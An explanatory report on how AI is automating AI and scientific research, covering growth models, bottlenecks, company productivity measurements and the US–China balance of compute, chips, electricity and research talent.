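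AI companies have gone furthest in using AI to do research. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over a working year of 250 days, that is $150,000, roughly a second salary. The top tenth of users each used more than $7,000 a day. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, though an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's.

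Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, can also be moved between projects faster than people, who may need to retrain. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. Over the following week the number of chips allocated to one kind of training run on Astra fell by 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other models.

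### AI in the idea production function

In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology is R^λ × A^(−β), where R is research effort, A is the level of technology, λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. When people did all the research, R could grow only as fast as researchers could be trained and hired. Once AI does research on AI, R also depends on A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips.

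Take the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on AI software and research effort rises in proportion to the quality of that software. We can then write A in place of R:

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the percentage growth rate rises as the software improves, which is called superexponential growth. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows even though research effort keeps rising, because the problems get harder faster than the number of researchers grows.

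Suppose the software takes 12 months to double in quality the first time. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. The equation gives infinite quality after 41 months, so something it leaves out must slow progress before then. With β at 1.5, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months.

The outcome therefore depends on the ratio λ/β. The ratio is about a third for the whole US economy. For chip density, the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of about 5, but denser chips alone don't produce research. AI software is the usual candidate for a fast loop because anyone with enough chips can test and use a new training method without building a factory.

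Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimates were a little below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on these results in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. In a companion study, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with a central value of 1.2. They gave a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

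The estimates range from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't settle much. More careful statistics may not fix the underlying data, because AI companies bought more chips in the same years that they hired more researchers. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the progress came from the people and how much from the additional experiments they could run.

The value of λ may also differ between AI and human researchers. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the more agents a company puts on a problem, the more they repeat each other, and predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential. This is plausible because copies of one model have the same training and will tend to have the same ideas. But agents can also read each other's results within seconds, which human laboratories have never been able to do. Nobody has a good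 estimate of which effect is larger.

### Why the slowest step matters

The extreme case assumes that AI does every part of the research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained that when a result requires several steps, and more of one step can't easily make up for too little of another, the steps that improve slowest eventually determine how fast the whole process improves. The parts of research that AI can't do therefore limit progress, however much AI improves the others. Charles Jones calls such steps weak links in later work, including *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

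A simple formula captures the case in which the steps follow one another. If AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI instantly completed the tasks that take up 80 percent of research time, the remaining 20 percent would still take as long as before. A five-year project would then take one year, so research could go at most five times faster. If AI made those tasks only ten times faster, the project would go 3.6 times faster. Any further speedup of the same tasks, even to infinite speed, would save less time than the first tenfold gain. Going from five times faster to ten would require halving the time the remaining tasks take.

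Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law, and AI companies have run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Experiments are more likely than code review to hold up AI research. Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. Without more chips, a million automated researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. The most important unknown in this debate is how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for experimental compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this, but their results were inconclusive.

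Training compute could be a constraint too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider the most extreme case, in which a better algorithm is useless until there is enough compute to exploit it. Automated research would then produce excellent methods that couldn't be used for years, until there were enough chips. They also offer a more hopeful explanation of this pattern, which is that companies kept buying more chips, so their researchers had reason to look only for methods suited to large models.

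There are also good replies to the bottleneck argument. The limit of five holds only while the automated share stays at 80 percent. At 90 percent the limit is ten, and at 95 percent it is twenty. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent runaway growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In its simulation, fully automating software research, together with 5 percent automation in other sectors, is enough to produce runaway growth within six years. Automation may not spread that fast, however, because the tasks left until last are presumably the hardest.

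Researchers can also change how they work. A chemist who used to test a hundred compounds may need to test only ten if AI picks them well. Each test takes as long as before, but the chemist runs fewer of them. Most laboratories would use AI this way, so applying Amdahl's law as if the number of tests were fixed would understate the gain.

A small difference in the share of research time taken up by human work can greatly change how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that they would need to work about five times faster. It puts the figure implied by another group's model at around eight, and a statement by Anthropic implies about forty. None of these estimates used the formula above, but under that formula they correspond to human work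 taking up 63, 57 and 51 percent of research time.

### Which sciences can go faster

The size of the slow part varies greatly between fields. Mathematics has almost none, because a proof needs no laboratory, and if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step. An AI system can therefore try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that work. Mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are worth proving and check that the formal statement means what they intended.

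AI research comes next, because a researcher can try a new training method on a small model and measure the result within hours. But some of the easiest things to improve have little room for improvement. For example, if the routines that run calculations on a chip already use 50 percent of its capacity, better code can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues, who give this example, expect growth to come in spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to measure and the remaining work then limits further progress. They also think mathematics and software could speed up while messier fields progress slowly.

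The effect of AI is harder to judge in biology. Working out the shape of a single protein could once take a doctoral student years, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most shapes in minutes. The US drug regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2021, the year DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, and 50 in 2024. These figures are good evidence of how long the other steps in drug development take, but only weak evidence that AlphaFold has done little for medicine, because nearly all the drugs approved in 2024 were in development before it existed.

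Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease and design a molecule. By early 2021 it had a candidate drug, after about 18 months of work that usually takes several years. The results of a trial in 71 patients appeared in mid-2025, and larger trials still had to follow. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI that could predict the failures would save more time than AI that designs molecules faster. But predicting them requires data on what drugs do in people, which come from trials.

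In materials science, the slow steps are making a substance and identifying it. DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. The same week, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had produced 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that it had made no new materials and that many of its products were known compounds it had misidentified. A much-quoted paper claimed that AI had helped scientists at an unnamed company discover 44 percent more materials, but MIT, where its author was a doctoral student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

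Some research also depends on construction. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile took ten years to build, and better reasoning about galaxies would not have sped up the construction. Most weapons research likewise requires building and testing physical equipment. Bosch had to run his ammonia reactors to find out that they would burst. AI may shorten the search for a better jet engine, but somebody still has to cast the blades and run the engine until something breaks. Software for attacking computer networks is an exception, because its developers can test it on other computers.

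Judgement is the hardest of the slow steps to assess. It includes choosing the problem, noticing that a result is too good to be true, and knowing when to give up. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal part of what its researchers' agents produce. But AI may soon be able to make more of these judgements. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that models released in 2025 did better half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

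### What the AI companies have measured

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research are smaller when they measure something closer to research results. Cunningham and colleagues collect several from Anthropic. The lines of code that each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, while staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In a wider survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Writing more code does not always mean writing better code, and people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think that people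 have become better at judging their own speed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's R&D Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the underlying scale, designed by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

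The rise is steep, but Anthropic compiled the index from its own documents and internal messages and used its own models to rate them. The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

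OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the preceding six months, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though the company's compute had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to increase less than measures like this one.

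In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, so the models could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors judged the agents' results and rejected both. A second run on one of the papers, with an OpenAI model, had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. Still, this is the only one of these tests in which people outside the AI companies judged complete pieces of research.

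Although the agents failed at original research, AI systems have done well at reproducing existing work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test called CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Unlike a reproduction, an original project often has no right answer that anyone knows in advance.

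### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use figures like these to ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the ratio λ/β;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
- the points of capability that come from better algorithms.

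They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. The third number is the rise in that score each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they estimate that λ/β is 1. The second number, the gain in research productivity from each extra point, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

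The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little measurable help. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

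The threshold of 15 percent is less solid than it looks, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that. The table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | λ/β | Gain per point needed |
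|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the last row, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. If staff productivity has only doubled, the gain is about 4 percent per point, which is too little on every row. But if productivity has risen fourfold and the whole gain came with the latest 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19 percent, and the loop would already have crossed the main threshold. A two-year average can hide a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and that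 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A newer METR investigation, for which staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic, suggests that some acceleration has already happened. As thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders can't check that part.

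This is the strongest evidence so far that research automation changes the pace of progress and not only the amount of code. But the acceleration is clear only when the comparison includes models Anthropic has not released. If the earlier period contains only public models, which enter the index months after a company builds them, some of the apparent acceleration comes from counting recent models sooner after they were built.

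Even if progress has doubled in speed, the feedback from AI to research may not be able to sustain itself. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI makes each chip more useful for research. Testing whether the feedback can sustain itself would require holding the supply of chips constant, which no company has tried. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the remaining tasks will be solved as quickly as the earlier ones were, which the bottleneck argument contradicts.

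Outsiders could better judge the pace of AI progress if companies published a shared measure of results. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes one, the error a model makes when it predicts text it has not seen. On OpenAI's scale, the error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Tracking this error over time would show whether improvement is speeding up, and nobody would have to estimate how much of the work Claude or Codex did. But companies would have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

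### More papers on fewer topics

The best evidence from outside the AI companies on how AI affects science as a whole comes from studies of publications. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, examines 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research team leaders more than a year earlier. But the AI papers covered an almost 5 percent narrower range of topics, and scientists who followed up the same AI paper engaged with one another 22 percent less.

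Hao and his colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers to questions with plenty of data, where it works best. A biologist with a good model of protein shapes has more reason to study proteins and less reason to collect beetles. Popular topics bring citations, so the individual researcher benefits, but science as a whole explores less. This would lower λ in the idea production function, because more researchers would be working on the same questions. If each scientist then published three times as many papers, total discoveries would rise by much less than that.

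The threefold difference probably overstates how much AI helps a scientist. Ambitious people with large laboratories may be the first to adopt new tools, and they would have published more than their peers even without them. The narrowing of 5 percent is modest. Most of the papers predate language models, so the study mainly covers older techniques such as image recognition. Language models could spread attention more widely by helping scientists read outside their own fields, or narrow it by giving thousands of them the same suggestion.

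Early results on language models are more about writing than discovery. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who appeared to have started using these models posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site for preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50 percent more on two sites for biology and social science. Polished prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but among papers that seemed to be written with AI, those with more elaborate prose were less likely to get into a journal.

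## Which countries hold the inputs to automated research

Automated research needs AI models, the chips and electricity to run them, people who can choose problems and judge results, and laboratories and factories for testing ideas. The United States has far more of some of these inputs than China and far less of others.

| Input | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
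| Leading designer's AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) |
| Electricity use, 2025 | 4,536 TWh | 10,573 TWh |
| Forecast growth in electricity use, 2026 | close to 2% | 5.5% |
| New science and engineering doctorates per year | 45,000 (2023) | 53,000 (2022) |
| Share of world manufacturing value added | 17% | 28% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,500 | 354,000 |

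(An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours.)

### Compute and models

Nobody has a full count of the world's AI chips, because their owners rarely publish what they have. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled public information on about 500 large systems. They found 75 percent of the computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China, but their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. These shares are still cited, for instance in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, as estimates for 2025–26. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in this kind of data as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

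Epoch AI has since counted chips instead of data centres. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chip sales to buyers and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The table shows the shares from a newer estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

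Smuggling probably explains much of the difference between the 5 and 10 percent estimates of China's share. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The world total is around 20 million, since Google owns about 5 million and that is roughly a quarter of it. Adding the median smuggling estimate to China's legal purchases brings its share to about 8.5 percent, with a range from 7 to 13 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent when measured by the electricity the chips draw, presumably because its chips are less efficient.

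None of these figures include the computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But the American lead is so large that the choice of measure hardly affects the ranking.

The United States also leads in frontier models, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which lists cheap models and many good AI engineers as China's strengths. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though low prices account for some of that gap.

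### Who can make the chips

American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), a rough market summary, two South Korean firms account for about 88 percent of high-bandwidth memory, and Japan accounts for over 90 percent of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits.

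China's biggest shortage at the moment is high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of this memory, which supply the logic with data. China is behind in both. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, lacks ASML's best machines, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. But even with SMIC's logic, Huawei could make many more AI chips if it had enough memory.

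Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and will get 9 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply, it would still reach only about 11 percent.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can write. Its Ascend 950DT may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 if it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI guesses. The chip might suit research agents, which spend much of their time writing text and code. But Epoch AI thinks Huawei can get enough memory for only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

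### Electricity, factories and people

China's electricity use grew by 503 TWh in 2025, according to figures from the energy think tank Ember reported by Switchgear Magazine. That is an average of 57 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues project that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, so that growth could power six of them. The growth forecasts in the table come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. At those rates, the United States would add about 10 gigawatts in 2026. That is barely enough for one such machine, and air conditioners and factories will use part of it.

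Abundant electricity doesn't make up for scarce chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. It draws 170 megawatts and cost 6.4 billion dollars, or 79,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each H100-equivalent would cost about 1,500 dollars a year, so free electricity would save less than 2 percent of the construction cost annually. The hardware in Colossus, the American company xAI's data centre, cost about 35,000 dollars per chip in March 2025, though the Horinger figure seems to include buildings, which would explain part of the difference. China has enough electricity to run more chips than it can get, while the United States is more likely to run short of electricity for its chips.

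China also has more places to make and test physical things. The manufacturing shares in the table are World Bank figures reported by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*. China installed about 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to industry data reported in Exame's *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades* (2026), and Chinese companies now supply more than half of the robots installed in China. By one industry count, China had also passed the United States in new clinical trials by 2024.

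Manufacturing output is a crude measure of the capacity to test ideas, because it includes products like steel bars and T-shirts. The United States still leads in aircraft, medicines and medical instruments, where testing is hardest. A Chinese research team can probably get a prototype of a new battery or motor made sooner than an American team can, but it is much less clear that this is true for a new jet engine.

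The United States depends heavily on foreigners for its science and engineering doctorates. Temporary visa holders earned 38 percent of them in 2024, and 61 percent of those in computing, according to NCSES, the statistical agency of the US National Science Foundation. Without them, American universities would have produced about 28,000 science and engineering doctorates, a little over half the Chinese number. Roughly three-quarters of the visa holders are still in the country five years after graduating, so most add to American research. But the number of foreign students in these subjects fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mainly at master's level.

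### How the ranking changes with the bottleneck

The American lead in chips and models should translate almost fully into a lead in mathematics and AI research. It helps less with projects that also have to wait for a factory or a laboratory.

Suppose a project consists of computing followed by physical testing, and each country's speed at each step is proportional to its share in the table. The United States then does the computing 7.2 times as fast as China, but its testing takes 1.65 times as long. If testing takes 30 percent of the Chinese project's time, the American project takes about 59 percent as long as the Chinese one. If testing takes 80 percent, the American project takes 35 percent longer. The two finish together when testing takes 57 percent of the Chinese project's time.

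The 57 percent is only an illustration, because national shares are a poor guide to the speed of any single project. But it shows how better AI could help China catch up. If AI speeds up the computing step in both countries, testing takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and China's factories matter more.

### Controls on chip exports

The US government has tried to keep the country's lead in compute by restricting exports. In October 2022 it stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and many tools for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed just within the limits, and the government tightened the limits in October 2023. It extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before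 it took effect.

The controls on chips have since loosened. The administration blocked the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, in April 2025 but agreed that summer to allow it again. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show that the sales will not leave American customers short of chip capacity.

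China has been less eager for these chips than many people expected. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had earned nothing yet from the H200 licences and didn't know whether China would let the chips in, but by April it was preparing to ship the H200s.

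The controls have almost certainly reduced the amount of compute in China. Before they began, China accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times what Huawei will make. That comparison overstates the controls' effect, because American demand has grown so fast that China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Chinese developers have still felt the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

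Some of China's apparent progress in making its own chips came from gaps in export controls. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 contained logic made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, which the company had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so output over the next two years should better show what China can make alone.

Evidence also suggests that the controls are pushing China to build a complete chip industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats this claim as open to question. China has also set up a chip investment fund, which is expected to reach 50 billion dollars,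 according to Qubit's *Kína az élre tör a globális tudományos versenyben, az USA foggal-körömmel védekezik*. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the controls, because China was already subsidising its chipmakers in 2014.

Supporters of selling the H200 to China say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei. The second argument is weak as long as memory limits Huawei's output. Huawei will sell every chip it can make, so most of the American chips would add to China's total. Three million H200s, the number considered in CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, would be more than three times Huawei's output for 2026. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, opposes the sales and claims that a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates,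 which imply that a hundredfold increase would put Huawei far above Nvidia's present level.

### The Genesis Mission, AI Plus and the five-year plan

Both governments also have programmes for using AI in science. President Trump launched the American one, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy must link the supercomputers, datasets and instruments of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and plan experiments. The department must also review its robotic laboratories, which could ease the bottleneck in testing.

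The government can't do this with its own machines alone. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of AI compute rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The department had therefore signed agreements with 24 organisations by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. Meanwhile, the administration has been asking Congress to cut much of the ordinary research budget, which pays for many of the people and experiments the platform would serve.

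China's AI Plus programme is much broader, covering industry, consumer goods, public services and government as well as science. It aims to have AI devices and agents in more than 70 percent of the relevant uses in 2027 and more than 90 percent in 2030. Science comes first among its six areas, with plans for AI models built for scientific work, research facilities redesigned around AI, and open scientific datasets. Most of the programme is about adoption, so it suits a country whose main advantage is its factories.

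China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for total R&D spending to grow by at least 7 percent a year, with more money for basic research and a push in AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion, according to a *Nature* feature by Xiaoying You, translated in ИноСМИ's *Китай сделал ставку на науку. Вот какие сферы станут его приоритетом* (2026). That target is below the past decade's average growth of more than 10 percent a year. The plan also directs AI research towards physical uses, above all robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

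The Department of Energy wants the Genesis Mission to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which means growth of about 7 percent a year. If China increased its research spending by 7 percent a year for ten years, it would nearly double its research effort, so the two targets would have a similar effect on the total amount of research. China's target is easier to check because a statistics office can add up spending, while there is no agreed measure of research productivity.

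### Suppliers that are hard to replace

If specialised equipment is the bottleneck, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have more influence than their size would suggest. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, which explains much of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's difficulty in making advanced chips.

But the United States limits how these countries can use their position. ASML's machines contain an American light source, so Washington can also block their sale. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence. In practice, these countries use their leverage over China largely at American request, and they have some bargaining power over the terms on which they supply the United States.

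The United States depends heavily on imported AI-related goods. Asia supplies 65 percent of the world's exports of these goods, and American imports of them have tripled since 2023, according to an Allianz Trade report covered in The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. China has the largest share of that trade, at 18 percent. It also refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. It suspended the controls for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month, and in return the United States suspended a rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies.

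In December 2025 the United States set up Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on supply chains from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The declaration isn't binding, and the Netherlands and Taiwan, the two suppliers hardest to replace, took part in the launch without signing. New mines and refineries take years to build, so the group can't quickly end its members' dependence on Chinese minerals.

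China is also vulnerable to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Epoch AI estimates that its economy is 2.7 times as exposed to them as the American one. That figure covers chips of all kinds, including those in cars and phones. The United States buys most AI chips, so for those alone it would lose more than China if TSMC stopped production.

### Small states with good science and little compute

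Switzerland, Denmark and Israel have excellent scientists but a tiny share of the world's AI chips. Even Germany, Japan and France, which are much larger research countries and used to be leaders in supercomputing, now have only marginal shares of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

If AI agents can do research with little human help, the amount of research a country does will depend on how many agents it can run, and its scientists could become less valuable. The European Union accounts for 18 percent of the world's output in knowledge- and technology-intensive industries, according to NCSES, but Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have only about 5 percent of the world's AI compute in 2031. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* examines whether AI might separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial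 Revolution did. If it does, countries that have prospered from their expertise could end up among the poorer ones.

The opposite argument is that a small country's main handicap in science is its lack of people, which it can partly make up for by renting AI. A Danish laboratory may have nobody trained in a particular branch of statistics, while a large American university has several people who are, so the Danes gain more from a model that can do that kind of analysis. Scientists may also become more valuable as long as AI can't do the whole job. By Amdahl's law, a scientist could finish five times as many projects if AI instantly did four-fifths of the work.

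Renting may be expensive, though. The median OpenAI researcher uses about $150,000 worth of AI a year. Giving that much to each of Denmark's roughly 50,000 researchers would cost $7.5 billion a year, well over half of what the country spends on R&D. But few scientists need as much AI as the people who build it, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast. A small country can also own a fairly powerful supercomputer. Switzerland's Alps has about 10,000 Nvidia chips, a twentieth of the number in Colossus in March 2025, and Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model.

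The optimistic argument fits present conditions better, since AI agents doing research still often need people to step in. It could fail quite suddenly, because a scientist who does the last fifth of the work is valuable only until AI can do that fifth too. Small states that can supply machines or data are safer. ASML's workshops, or Denmark's decades of health records on its whole population, would be worth more in a world full of AI researchers, which would all need machines to run on and data to study. Renting also leaves a country dependent on foreign companies and governments that could cut off its access.

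Some small states are trying to use their energy and money to acquire these inputs. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 70,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Neither country has a scientific base comparable to Switzerland's, so they will show how much research a country with few scientists of its own can get from compute.

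## Whether a lead in AI would widen or leak away

A country that buys its first large batch of AI chips this year starts well behind the United States. Whether it can catch up depends on whether leads in AI tend to grow or shrink. Proportional leads in total output tend to stay the same when economies grow at the same rate. If American output is eight times Britain's and both economies grow by 2 percent a year, American output will still be eight times Britain's in a century.

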